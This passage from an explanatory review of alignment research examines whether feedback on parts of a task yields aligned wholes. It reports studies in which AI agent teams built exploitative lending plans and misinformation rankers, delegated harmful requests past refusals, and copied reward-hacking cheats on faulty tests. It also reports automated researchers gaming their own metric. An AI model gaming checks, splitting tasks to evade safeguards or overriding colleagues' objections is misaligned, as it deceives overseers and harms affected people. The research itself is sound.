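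Results have been weaker on tasks with several connected requirements. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on AI agents, reports a recurring finding that skill at subtasks does not reliably add up to success on the whole task. When GPT-4 planned trips lasting several days, it could often satisfy any single requirement, but only 0.6% of its plans satisfied all of them. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and combining them with programs that checked the plan raised this to about 65%. These models are now old, and the experiments again measured correctness, but the largest improvement came from a system that checked the requirements together.

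### When ratings of the parts are enough

These experiments leave open what feedback on small pieces could achieve in principle. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) answers this for a simplified case. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses a series of goals, and low-level policies choose the actions that reach each goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had already suggested this as a route to scalable oversight, but warned that the lower-level agents might not serve the real goals of the agent above them.

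Suppose an AI has to write an essay of ten 200-word arguments, and a person can reliably rate at most 200 words at a time. A high-level policy decides which argument comes next, and a low-level policy writes it, so nobody has to rate all 2,000 words at once.

Yan and Lipton prove that if the person gives numerical ratings, rating the low-level work is enough. The essay's total shortfall from the best essay possible under the given way of setting goals is at most roughly the sum of the shortfalls on the individual arguments. On average, it shrinks towards zero as training continues. Leike and colleagues had left open whether errors would grow from one level to the next, and in this setting they only add up.

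The proof depends on several conditions:

- The value of the whole is the sum of the ratings of its steps.
- Every goal is achievable, so the AI can always write the chosen argument in 200 words.
- Someone supplies a good way of setting goals, because the AI only learns to do as well as those goals allow.
- The low-level policies earn a large bonus for reaching their goals.

Without the bonus, a low-level policy could write a beautiful paragraph that the rest of the essay can't build on. Yan and Lipton make the bonus at least twice the highest total rating that the whole essay could earn, so each argument starts where the high-level policy expected the last one to finish.

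The sum in the first condition allows more interaction between steps than it seems to, because a step's rating can depend on the current state. For an essay, that state is everything written so far, so someone rating the fifth argument can mark it down for repeating the second. The theory limits how much new text the person has to rate, not how much they already know.

In the dinner example, if the state included the tables already booked, a judge could give the second table at B a low rating, and the ratings would add up to a sensible verdict on the whole plan. Mai and colleagues' proxy isn't given this state. Giving it a history of what the system has already done might be one of the easier improvements to their method, at least while that history is short enough for the proxy to understand.

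Comparisons are less informative than numerical ratings. Suppose people judge which of two paragraphs for an essay argues better about cost, and which of two others argues better about fairness. Their answers don't show whether the essay should argue about cost or fairness. Yan and Lipton prove that for any deterministic way of learning the high-level policy from such comparisons, there is a case in which the shortfall never disappears, however many comparisons people make. People may therefore have to compare the high-level plans too.

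People could compare the AI's plans in two ways. They could judge a plan by how well the AI currently carries out each part, which requires them to keep track of its abilities as it improves. Or they could assume that it carries out every part perfectly, which is easier but leads them to misjudge what will happen. With the easier method, the part of the error that comes from limited low-level feedback falls only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many with the more demanding method. If the low-level comparisons cover everything that matters in the high-level choice, people don't need to compare plans.

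These are theorems, and Yan and Lipton did not run an experiment. The theorems apply to alignment to the extent that the ratings express what people want from the whole. The proxy in Mai and colleagues' loop gives numerical scores, but nobody has shown that these scores add up to the value of a complete solution.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even if correct parts guarantee a correct whole, checking the parts works only if someone can find the faulty one. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates about physics problems in which one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In these debates, finding the faulty part had become impossible.

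The dishonest debater would split a false claim into smaller claims, and split those again, so that neither debater knew which of them was false. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater could say only that there had to be a mistake somewhere. An opponent could make the same vague complaint about an honest argument, which could be just as long and complicated, so the judge had no good way to tell the two apart.

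If an argument has 1,000 small claims and one is false, someone who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Checking a sample is enough only if the argument is short, or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes.

The difficulty arises, for example, when x is the product of two very large prime numbers. A quick test can establish that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that x is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which, even if they divide the ranges further.

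Amplification has the same weakness if a person splits a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. The final answer may be wrong, and finding out why could require checking the entire tree of subquestions. In Mai and colleagues' method, the planner might learn to produce such splits, since the proxy gives a high score to any part whose fault it does not detect.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of debate that limits the damage. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into claims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination, but does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that claim in turn, and this continues until the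 claims are simple enough for a person to judge. If she is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to its size. If she is wrong, she loses points.

If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still say that they cannot all be true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that she is right and loses 0.9 the other time. She gains nothing on average, so there is no longer any benefit in hiding the flaw from both debaters.

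In general, the paper proves that Bob can find probabilities that Alice cannot reliably fault, using not much more computing power than she has. A dishonest Alice therefore cannot expect to gain from obfuscation. An honest Alice can be sure of a positive reward on average, whatever Bob does, but only if the argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim that arises from her way of splitting it.

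Stability means that small doubts about the claims produce only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them did. Overturning that conclusion would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead requires all of 100 claims to be true, ρ is 100, and a 0.1% doubt about each claim could add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

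Some correct arguments are unavoidably delicate, and this kind of debate will reject them because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as erring on the side of safety. For software, Alice would have to supply enough tests that her case is convincing even if Bob doubts any one of them.

The method also has practical drawbacks. An honest Alice can be sure of a reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ = 4 and one in a hundred million if ρ = 100, which would be very hard to use as a training signal. The computing power Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each split. Going from two claims to ten multiplies the bound on that computing power by about 84 million, so each split has to contain few claims.

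An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error, but the theorem is still about idealised debaters and does not show that trained models would behave the same way.

It is also a theorem about correctness. People judge only the simplest claims, and a known rule is then used to combine the right answers to the parts into the right answer to the whole. Such a rule is easy to state for a question about prime numbers, but for the school plan it would have to specify how the plan's fairness depends on the ranking, the places and the order in which the program assigns them. Mai and colleagues hope their planner will learn something like this rule, but the debate can't begin until somebody has it.

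## What teams of AI agents show about aligned parts

Nobody has reported training a planner the way Mai and colleagues propose, but developers already run similar systems, in which one AI model splits up a job and others do the parts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Anthropic advises using its expensive model Claude Fable 5 as the planner and the cheaper Sonnet 5 for the parts. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, this combination achieved 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone at 46% of the cost.

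Teams of AI agents are the nearest available test of whether aligned parts make an aligned whole. The models have had alignment training, and researchers can give the same job to one agent and to a team built from the same model. But in these experiments, no proxy scores each part for alignment, and no planner learns from such scores. The agents also often message one another, whereas the proxy in Mai and colleagues' proposal only receives subtasks from the planner and returns solutions. The experiments therefore show what happens without the training they propose.

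### A thousand agents and one theorem

Very large teams of agents have succeeded at work that a program can check as a whole. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anthropic reports that the agents worked largely on their own for eleven days, writing the intermediate statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

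According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Lean then checked the finished proof, and another program confirmed that the agents had proved the theorem as mathematicians normally state it. Without the second check, a valid proof of a slightly different theorem could have passed.

The teams have since grown. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of the theorem using general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Formalising the proof took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports another project, in which more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed a working operating system in eight days.

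These projects show that AI planners can split enormous jobs and put the pieces back together, but they provide much less evidence about alignment. Lean corresponds to the verifier in Mai and colleagues' method, and a proof that passes it is practically all anyone wanted, but no such program can confirm that people would endorse a bank's lending strategy.

Splitting tasks does not always improve ordinary performance either. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) tested 180 arrangements of agents and found that teams did much better on tasks whose parts can be done at the same time, but worse on tasks where each step depends on the last. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal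 with each other as equals. Mai and colleagues' planner would use the proxy much like a tool, so it should avoid some of the trouble other teams have had.

### The same model alone and in a team

Shen and colleagues gave 12 jobs to single agents and to teams, using Claude Opus 4.1 for both in their main experiment. In every job, the business goal conflicted with Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour. Ten were consultancy jobs based on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. In the consultancy teams, agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web searcher, and emailed one another until one of them wrote the final proposal. The other two were programming jobs, in which a project manager split the work among coders who approved one another's code.

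Seven AI models graded each consultancy proposal for business value and for ethics, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. For the programming jobs, they ran the finished programs and measured the results. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the single consultant the list of roles and told it to imagine a discussion among the colleagues before writing.

On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. One of the largest gaps was in a task where a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Shen and colleagues report that single agents averaged 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics in this task, while teams averaged 0.8 and 0.35. The bank's data showed that it earned most from groups that included poorer households, who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers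 and suggested helping people improve their finances instead. One team proposed targeting low-income postcodes, selling customers there loans with automatic offers to refinance, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

The scoring exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Refusals get very high ethics scores, and graders are told to lower the business value score of a proposal that switches to a more ethical problem. But when the researchers left out all the refusals, the single agents' average lead on ethics only fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave them 0.85 and 0.42.

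The teams' proposals also varied more. On the loan job, some team runs combined a high ethics score with a middling business score, which a bank might prefer to either of the typical results.

### How a team loses sight of the goal

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to see what had gone wrong. In the programming jobs, the agents solved their subproblems separately, and none kept track of the overall ethical goal. If the project manager did not write a constraint into a subtask, the coders tended to drop it.

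In the consultancy teams, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, just did their assigned work. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then left those colleagues out of later conversations, so an agent that refused to take part rarely stopped the proposal. Other agents tried to be helpful by adding a warning or a compliance plan to a harmful suggestion instead of rejecting it.

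Reviewers didn't reliably help. Coders who had to approve a colleague's work tended to run the existing tests and accept it without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In one case, a coder wrote a fairly balanced way of ranking news articles, then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

That job was to recommend 50 articles that would get as many views as possible, with less than 5% misinformation. The researchers had given false articles more views on average, so honesty came at a cost. In one run, an agent wrote documentation stating that the system would minimise the spread of misinformation. A different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles by

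0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

With both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, an article that the system was certain was false got 1.0, and one that it was certain was true got 0.3. The false articles went to the top, and 44 of the 50 recommendations were misinformation. A single agent given the same job ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

so a certainly false article kept only 30% of its engagement score. It recommended 10 false articles, which was still well over the limit, and earned 2.7 million views to the team's 4.1 million.

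A judge who saw only the team's ranking code might well have approved it, because fact-checkers could sensibly use the same code to choose which articles to look at first. The documentation was also fine by itself. The system failed because of how its parts fitted together, as did the dinner program that booked seven tables.

But Shen and colleagues did not score the parts separately, so we can't tell from the study how many of the failures were of this kind. In the loan job, a careful judge could have objected to one part on its own, such as a loan designed to keep poor customers refinancing. Mai and colleagues' proxy might have stopped that plan.

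### A newer model nearly closes the gap

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model whose developers had specifically tested its safety as an agent. The table shows the teams' average score minus the single agents' average score.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
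| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the sepsis job, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score depended on how many sepsis cases the program missed. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared for this job and the consultancy jobs, although a few teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

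In the news job, by contrast, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics score by about 0.21 for both single agents and teams, so the gap between them stayed the same size. But a team of Opus 4.5 agents scored higher than a single agent of the older model. For someone deciding whether to use such a team, that improvement may matter more than the remaining gap.

Changing the structure of the teams had much less effect than changing the model. Shen and colleagues built 90 consultancy teams at random, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups and other arrangements. The share of agents they had told to ignore ethics made a clear difference. In the programming jobs, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored lower on ethics than single agents, but there was little sign that larger teams scored lower than smaller ones.

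Some models showed no consistent gap between teams and single agents, but the reasons are not encouraging. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when working alone. Teams of GPT-5 mini often failed to send or format their emails correctly, so single agents frequently did better on business as well.

### Passing a harmful request to another model

Shen and colleagues' agents faced temptations within ordinary business tasks. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead gave six models 49 plainly harmful requests. They compared how often a model fully carried out a request when it worked alone and when one copy could delegate the request to another.

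| Model | Alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% |

For Kimi and Gemini, the change is only two of the 49 requests. Claude's count fell from ten requests to two, which shows that delegation can add protection, because either of two models might then refuse a harmful request.

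The increases are harder to interpret. The second column counts requests that the model fully carried out. The third counts cases in which the second copy fully carried out whatever the first had passed on, even if the first had removed the harmful purpose. GPT-5 and Gemini passed on the harmful purpose in 2% of cases. Ying and colleagues think that these models often failed to remove all of it, but some cases in the third column may have been harmless.

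DeepSeek's rate still increased after allowing for this objection. Its first copy removed the harmful purpose from 24% of the original 49 requests. Even if the second copy carried out all of those, it must have carried out at least another 53% with the harmful purpose intact, compared with 31% for DeepSeek alone. The researchers also put the delegating copy under pressure to perform, so delegation may not explain the whole increase.

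People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that dividing a task among agents can hide its purpose from safeguards that inspect each part separately.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent that behaves well alone may misbehave when it sees that other agents have got away with it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

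When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, the agents could read a record that showed other agents' earlier code and whether the system had accepted each piece. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated without an example to follow. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

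Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code, which is fairly close to having a proxy judge each part. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing it. The proxy in Mai and colleagues' method might work well against this kind of cheating, since each cheat is a fault in a single part and the proxy doesn't need to see earlier solutions. A system that lets agents learn from one another's work would also have to control which work they can see.

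The effect didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, one planted cheat led 11% of agents to cheat in the next round and 30% three rounds later. With warnings from honest agents, the 30% fell to 12%. When the agents moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

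Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a similar gap between individual and group behaviour. Interaction between agents can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, depending on the size of the group.

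In one of Vaid's variations, the record showed an accepted cheat and a line saying that an audit had since reversed the decision. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still copied the cheat. If agents treat other old approvals the same way, a team that keeps examples of past work may go on applying standards that people have given up, even after developers have updated the judge. Vaid used only faulty programming tests, and agents may find it easier to follow an explicit change in what people want.

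### Whether order matters more than alignment

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* argues that what matters is how agents interact, rather than how large or well aligned the models are. Its evidence comes from four agents that decide whether to approve invented credit applications. Topology means which agents see each other's work, in what order, and how the system combines their decisions. The agents act as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement they speak in turn and the last one decides, and the researchers tried all 24 possible orders.

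With a small model, approval rates ranged from 67% to more than 95% depending on the order of the agents. Rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. They also varied with larger models, but the paper gives the range as 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another. Its figures for the small model are also inconsistent.

The larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake, so the later agents added very little. Having the agents judge separately removed the effect of order, but a small model that combined their verdicts approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. A larger model in the same role approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit.

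These results support the claim that order can matter a lot. They don't show that order matters more than alignment, because the researchers kept the agents' instructions the same and never compared well-aligned and badly aligned versions of a model. Shen and colleagues did compare models with different training, and found that the model mattered far more than the team's structure. But their teams exchanged emails over several rounds, which may make order less important than in a chain where each agent speaks once. The credit experiments also used older open models on synthetic cases.

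The effect of order is a reason to worry about how Mai and colleagues' method recombines solutions. The planner decides which solution comes first and what information each later step gets. As with the school places, the proxy's scores would be the same whether the order was good or bad.

### What carries over to a trained planner

None of these studies tests part-to-complete generalization, because none rewarded a planner for aligned parts and then measured the whole. But they weaken one reason for expecting it. Mai and colleagues hope that a planner will combine parts well because it understands the intent behind the scores. Opus 4.1 evidently understood what was wrong with exploiting poor borrowers, since it refused to do so when working alone. In a team, that understanding often did not affect the result. A planner would have to apply what it knows both when it writes the subtasks and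 when it combines the solutions.

Their planner has an advantage over the consultancy teams because it sees the whole task and combines the parts itself, like the single agent, which usually kept track of the ethical problem. The project manager in the programming jobs is a less encouraging comparison, because it also received the whole task, including the ethical concern, yet the constraint disappeared between its instructions and the finished program. However, it was not trained with rewards for aligned subtasks, which might have taught it to write such constraints down.

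The results with Opus 4.5 are the most favourable to the hypothesis. Whatever made that model better also improved its teams, which behaved nearly as well as a single agent in two of the three settings. This suggests that good behaviour can carry over to a team's combined work. But the study doesn't identify which part of the model's training was responsible, and in the news job the model improved without closing the gap between teams and single agents.

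The loan job also shows a problem with the proposed reward, R + Σrᵢ. The single agent's best response was to reject the plan it was asked for. A planner that did the same would earn zero, because it would produce no partial solutions and nothing that passed the verifier. If it instead built the lending scheme from four parts with alignment scores of 0.5 each, it would earn 2 from the parts alone, plus R if the scheme met the bank's targets. Training would therefore favour building the scheme unless developers also rewarded justified refusals, and someone would have to look at the whole task to decide which refusals were justified.

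A recently changed value could be even easier to lose than the one these teams dropped. Opus 4.1 had already learned to avoid exploiting people, and each agent in the team had that training. In Mai and colleagues' loop, people first teach a new value to the proxy, and the planner then has to infer it from scores on separate parts. Those scores would not reflect a new objection to a combination of parts.

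## Measuring and improving the step from parts to whole

Part-to-complete generalization is hard to test because it matters most on tasks whose complete solutions nobody can judge. Researchers can still test it by choosing tasks that are too hard for the AI's supervisors but not for experts, and having the experts score the results.

### Supervision by people who know too little

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of experiment in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Anthropic illustrates it with her example of medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with much outdated and mistaken advice. People without medical training try to make it give only good advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, until they are convinced they have succeeded.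 Doctors then compare the model's advice with that of a model they supervised themselves. The researchers improve the method of supervision and repeat the experiment. They want a method that non-experts can get right the first time, because on the hardest tasks there will be no experts to correct them.

In 2022, Anthropic tried a simplified version. Participants answered specialised exam questions, and questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult. They could discuss each question with a language model that often made mistakes.

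| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

People therefore got better answers out of the model than it gave alone. But the experiment was easier than the real problem, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. The results also come from only four people per task, after the researchers left out one person from each group who had beaten the model without help. The participants were overconfident, too. Answers given 99% confidence in their combined vote were right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the story questions. In a full sandwiching experiment, people this confident might stop supervising too early.

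Mai and colleagues suggest using sandwiching when an AI agent carries out risky tasks that normally require an expert. A non-expert would give feedback only on the partial solutions. They don't work out an example, but the agent could plan the care of patients who are leaving hospital. Non-experts can judge whether a letter explains a medicine clearly, or whether an appointment suits someone who cannot drive. Doctors and nurses would then score the complete plans.

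Experts can say what a plan will do to a patient, but they have no special authority over what the patient should want. A test of alignment would therefore also need patients to score the plans after the experts explain the consequences. Without the patients' scores, the experiment would measure only whether the plans are medically sound.

### How much feedback on parts recovers

Mai and colleagues call for measurements of part-to-complete generalization but do not define one. The measure below is this reference's own adaptation of one that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used for a related problem. Researchers would train three copies of the same planner and have experts and patients score their complete solutions to new tasks:

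- N is the average score of a planner that learned only from the verifier.
- P is the average score of a planner that also learned from the proxy's scores for the parts.
- W is the average score of a planner that learned from the verifier and from alignment scores for complete solutions.

The share of the gap that feedback on parts recovers is

G = (P − N) / (W − N).

If N is 40, W is 80 and P is 70, feedback on parts gains 30 of the 40 points that feedback on the whole gains, so G is 0.75. A value of 0 means feedback on parts did not help, and a negative value means it made the complete solutions worse.

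The share G can mislead when it is reported without the scores used to calculate it. If N is 78 and W is 80, an error of one point in P changes G by 0.5. If N is 40 and both P and W are 50, G is a perfect 1 even though the plans are still poor. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does not report such a share because its models sometimes did better with limited supervision than with full supervision, which would put G above 1.

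A fair test also needs controls:

- The copies should practise on the same tasks, with equal amounts of training and feedback, and the researchers should repeat each run several times.
- Another copy should get full marks for every part regardless of quality, because the incentive to create more parts could by itself change the complete solutions.
- The planner without alignment feedback should get a good prompt asking it to respect people's wishes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that training without any human labels can match or exceed human supervision. If a better prompt raised N to 65 and left P and W at 70 and 80, G would fall to 0.33.
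- Experts should score the parts as well, to separate failures of combination from failures of a single part.
- In some tasks, the verifier should slightly favour a harmful combination, since training will then push the planner towards it.

The same people should grade every solution without knowing which planner produced it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) did this in a study of AI-assisted social science, in which three experts graded all 280 runs. The study also counted a supervisor's decision to stop a flawed project as a success. A test of planners should likewise credit justified refusals, which the proposed reward does not.

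The values should also change partway through training. Suppose patients come to prefer recovering at home. Researchers teach the proxy this preference and continue training one planner with the updated proxy's scores. A second planner continues with the old proxy, and a third gets feedback on complete plans from people who hold the new preference. If the planners score 56, 50 and 78 respectively by the new values, G is (56 − 50)/(78 − 50), or about 0.21, even if it was 0.75 before the change.

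Researchers should try at least two kinds of change, one that shows up in single parts and one that shows up only in the whole. A preference for home visits over hospital beds is the first kind, so the proxy can pass it on. But patients may accept each home visit and still come to object to six different visitors in one day. The planner would have to infer that objection, because no single visit is at fault.

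### Learning from a weaker judge

Mai and colleagues hope for a high G because AI models have generalized well from limited supervision before. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then trained a much larger model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. The larger model usually did better than the small one, even though it could have copied the small model's mistakes. The researchers measured how much it closed the gap between the small model's performance and the performance the larger model reached when trained on correct answers.

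On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. But strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, the task closest to alignment. When the teacher was much weaker, strong models tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learned its mistakes.

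Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak teacher only has to indicate which of the strong model's existing abilities to use. They warn that their experiments may have made this artificially easy, because GPT-4's training data included plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well. A model beyond human ability would have no such examples of work at its level. It might also be better at predicting what its supervisors would say, and learn to do that instead of doing the task well.

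Later work supports this explanation. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models generalized from weak supervision in subjects covered extensively in their earlier training, and failed in others. Some of the models that failed earned higher rewards by memorising answers that their written reasoning did not support. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds theoretical limits. The weak teacher has to be reasonably accurate, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the strong model should not train on its answers for too long.

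In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods for learning people's preferences between chat answers, and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another method they found failed on programming.

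These results come from small models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also exploited the measure. In the mathematics test, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning from the teacher. Anyone who used G to develop better planners would face the same risk and would need a final test on tasks not used in development.

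### Learning from easier tasks

Sun and colleagues tested supervision that is correct but covers only easier problems. They used competition mathematics with five levels of difficulty and gave their models solutions only for the three easier levels. One model learned to write solutions and another to judge them. On the two harder levels, the judge still helped pick the best of many attempts and supplied rewards for further training. Models trained this way, with human supervision only on easy problems, could outperform models trained on correct answers at all levels.

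This is encouraging for a proxy that learns from people on ordinary tasks and then has to judge parts of harder ones. But later studies found more limited generalization. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into ten groups by how well thousands of language models had done on them. Models trained on one group did best on neighbouring groups. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on hard mathematics problems could still solve easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did not improve in the same way on hard ones. These findings don't contradict the results of Sun and colleagues, because it was mainly their judge that carried over to harder problems.

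All of these tasks have right answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. None of the methods they tested did this reliably, including one that learned from easier questions. In another test, methods meant to identify factually correct statements tended to detect the speaker's political leaning instead. A planner could similarly learn a prominent feature of the parts people approve instead of their reasons for approving them.

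### Why the analogy is weak

In both kinds of experiment, the supervisor gives some information about the kind of output that matters. Even when supervision covers only easy problems, these are smaller questions of the same kind, whereas the proxy never evaluates a combination of parts.

A weak judge comparing the complete ranked and alphabetical programs for school places might prefer the better one only 60% of the time, but a strong planner could still learn from that slight preference. The proxy gives the parts of both programs the same scores, so no number of examples would favour either program, and the planner has to rely on what it already knows about fairness.

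Mai and colleagues criticise the other methods for assuming that a weak supervisor can give useful feedback on at least some examples, which may not be true of very advanced tasks. Their planner is supposed to create subtasks that the proxy can always judge. That solves the problem they identify, but the proxy's feedback is then about the subtasks rather than the whole task.

Developers could add feedback on complete solutions to small tasks. People can judge a whole plan for a village with 20 children, and adding those judgements to a planner's training data would at least give it examples of good and bad combinations of parts. The planner would then have to generalize from small plans to large ones, as in the easy-to-hard experiments. But going from 20 children to 20,000 is a large step, and some problems might never appear in a village, where the nearest school may have room for everyone.

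### Three ways to improve the combination

Mai and colleagues propose three remedies, none of which they have tested. One is to restrict how the planner may combine parts, for instance to a simple sequence or a tree. They point out that the program that booked seven tables loops through the guests and, for each guest, through the restaurants that guest likes. A rule against such nested loops would have prevented that program.

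But the rule would not have prevented the seven bookings. The planner could list every restaurant the guests mention in one loop, then book a table at each in a second, separate loop. The rule would also allow the alphabetical program for school places, which is a plain sequence of steps. A rule about effects, such as allowing only one booking per dinner, would work better, but somebody has to think of it beforehand. Restrictions also rule out good solutions. A planner arranging a week of dinners might reasonably use a loop over the evenings with a loop over the guests inside it.

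Another remedy is to make subtasks nearly as large as a person can understand and check, so that the recombination contains less of the important logic. The planner could then assign a single routine that finds a restaurant for the whole group and books it, and the proxy could spot unnecessary bookings inside the routine. However, larger subtasks take longer to judge and leave more room for mistakes.

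It is also hard to know where the limit is. Kordi and colleagues found that measures of how hard a question is for people, such as school grade, mostly had little relation to how hard it was for language models. So a planner that judged difficulty by its own experience, or by that of the proxy, could choose subtasks that people cannot check. And even if a plan has a thousand well-chosen parts, the step that recombines them is too large for anyone to judge at once.

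Restricting the structure and controlling the size could work better together. If the planner combined the thousand parts ten at a time, it would have 100 small combinations, then 10 larger ones, then a final one. The proxy could judge all 111 if a short description of each group was enough. This resembles how OpenAI's models summarised novels and has the same weakness. If two parts in different groups affect each other, the short descriptions may leave out the details that would show this interaction.

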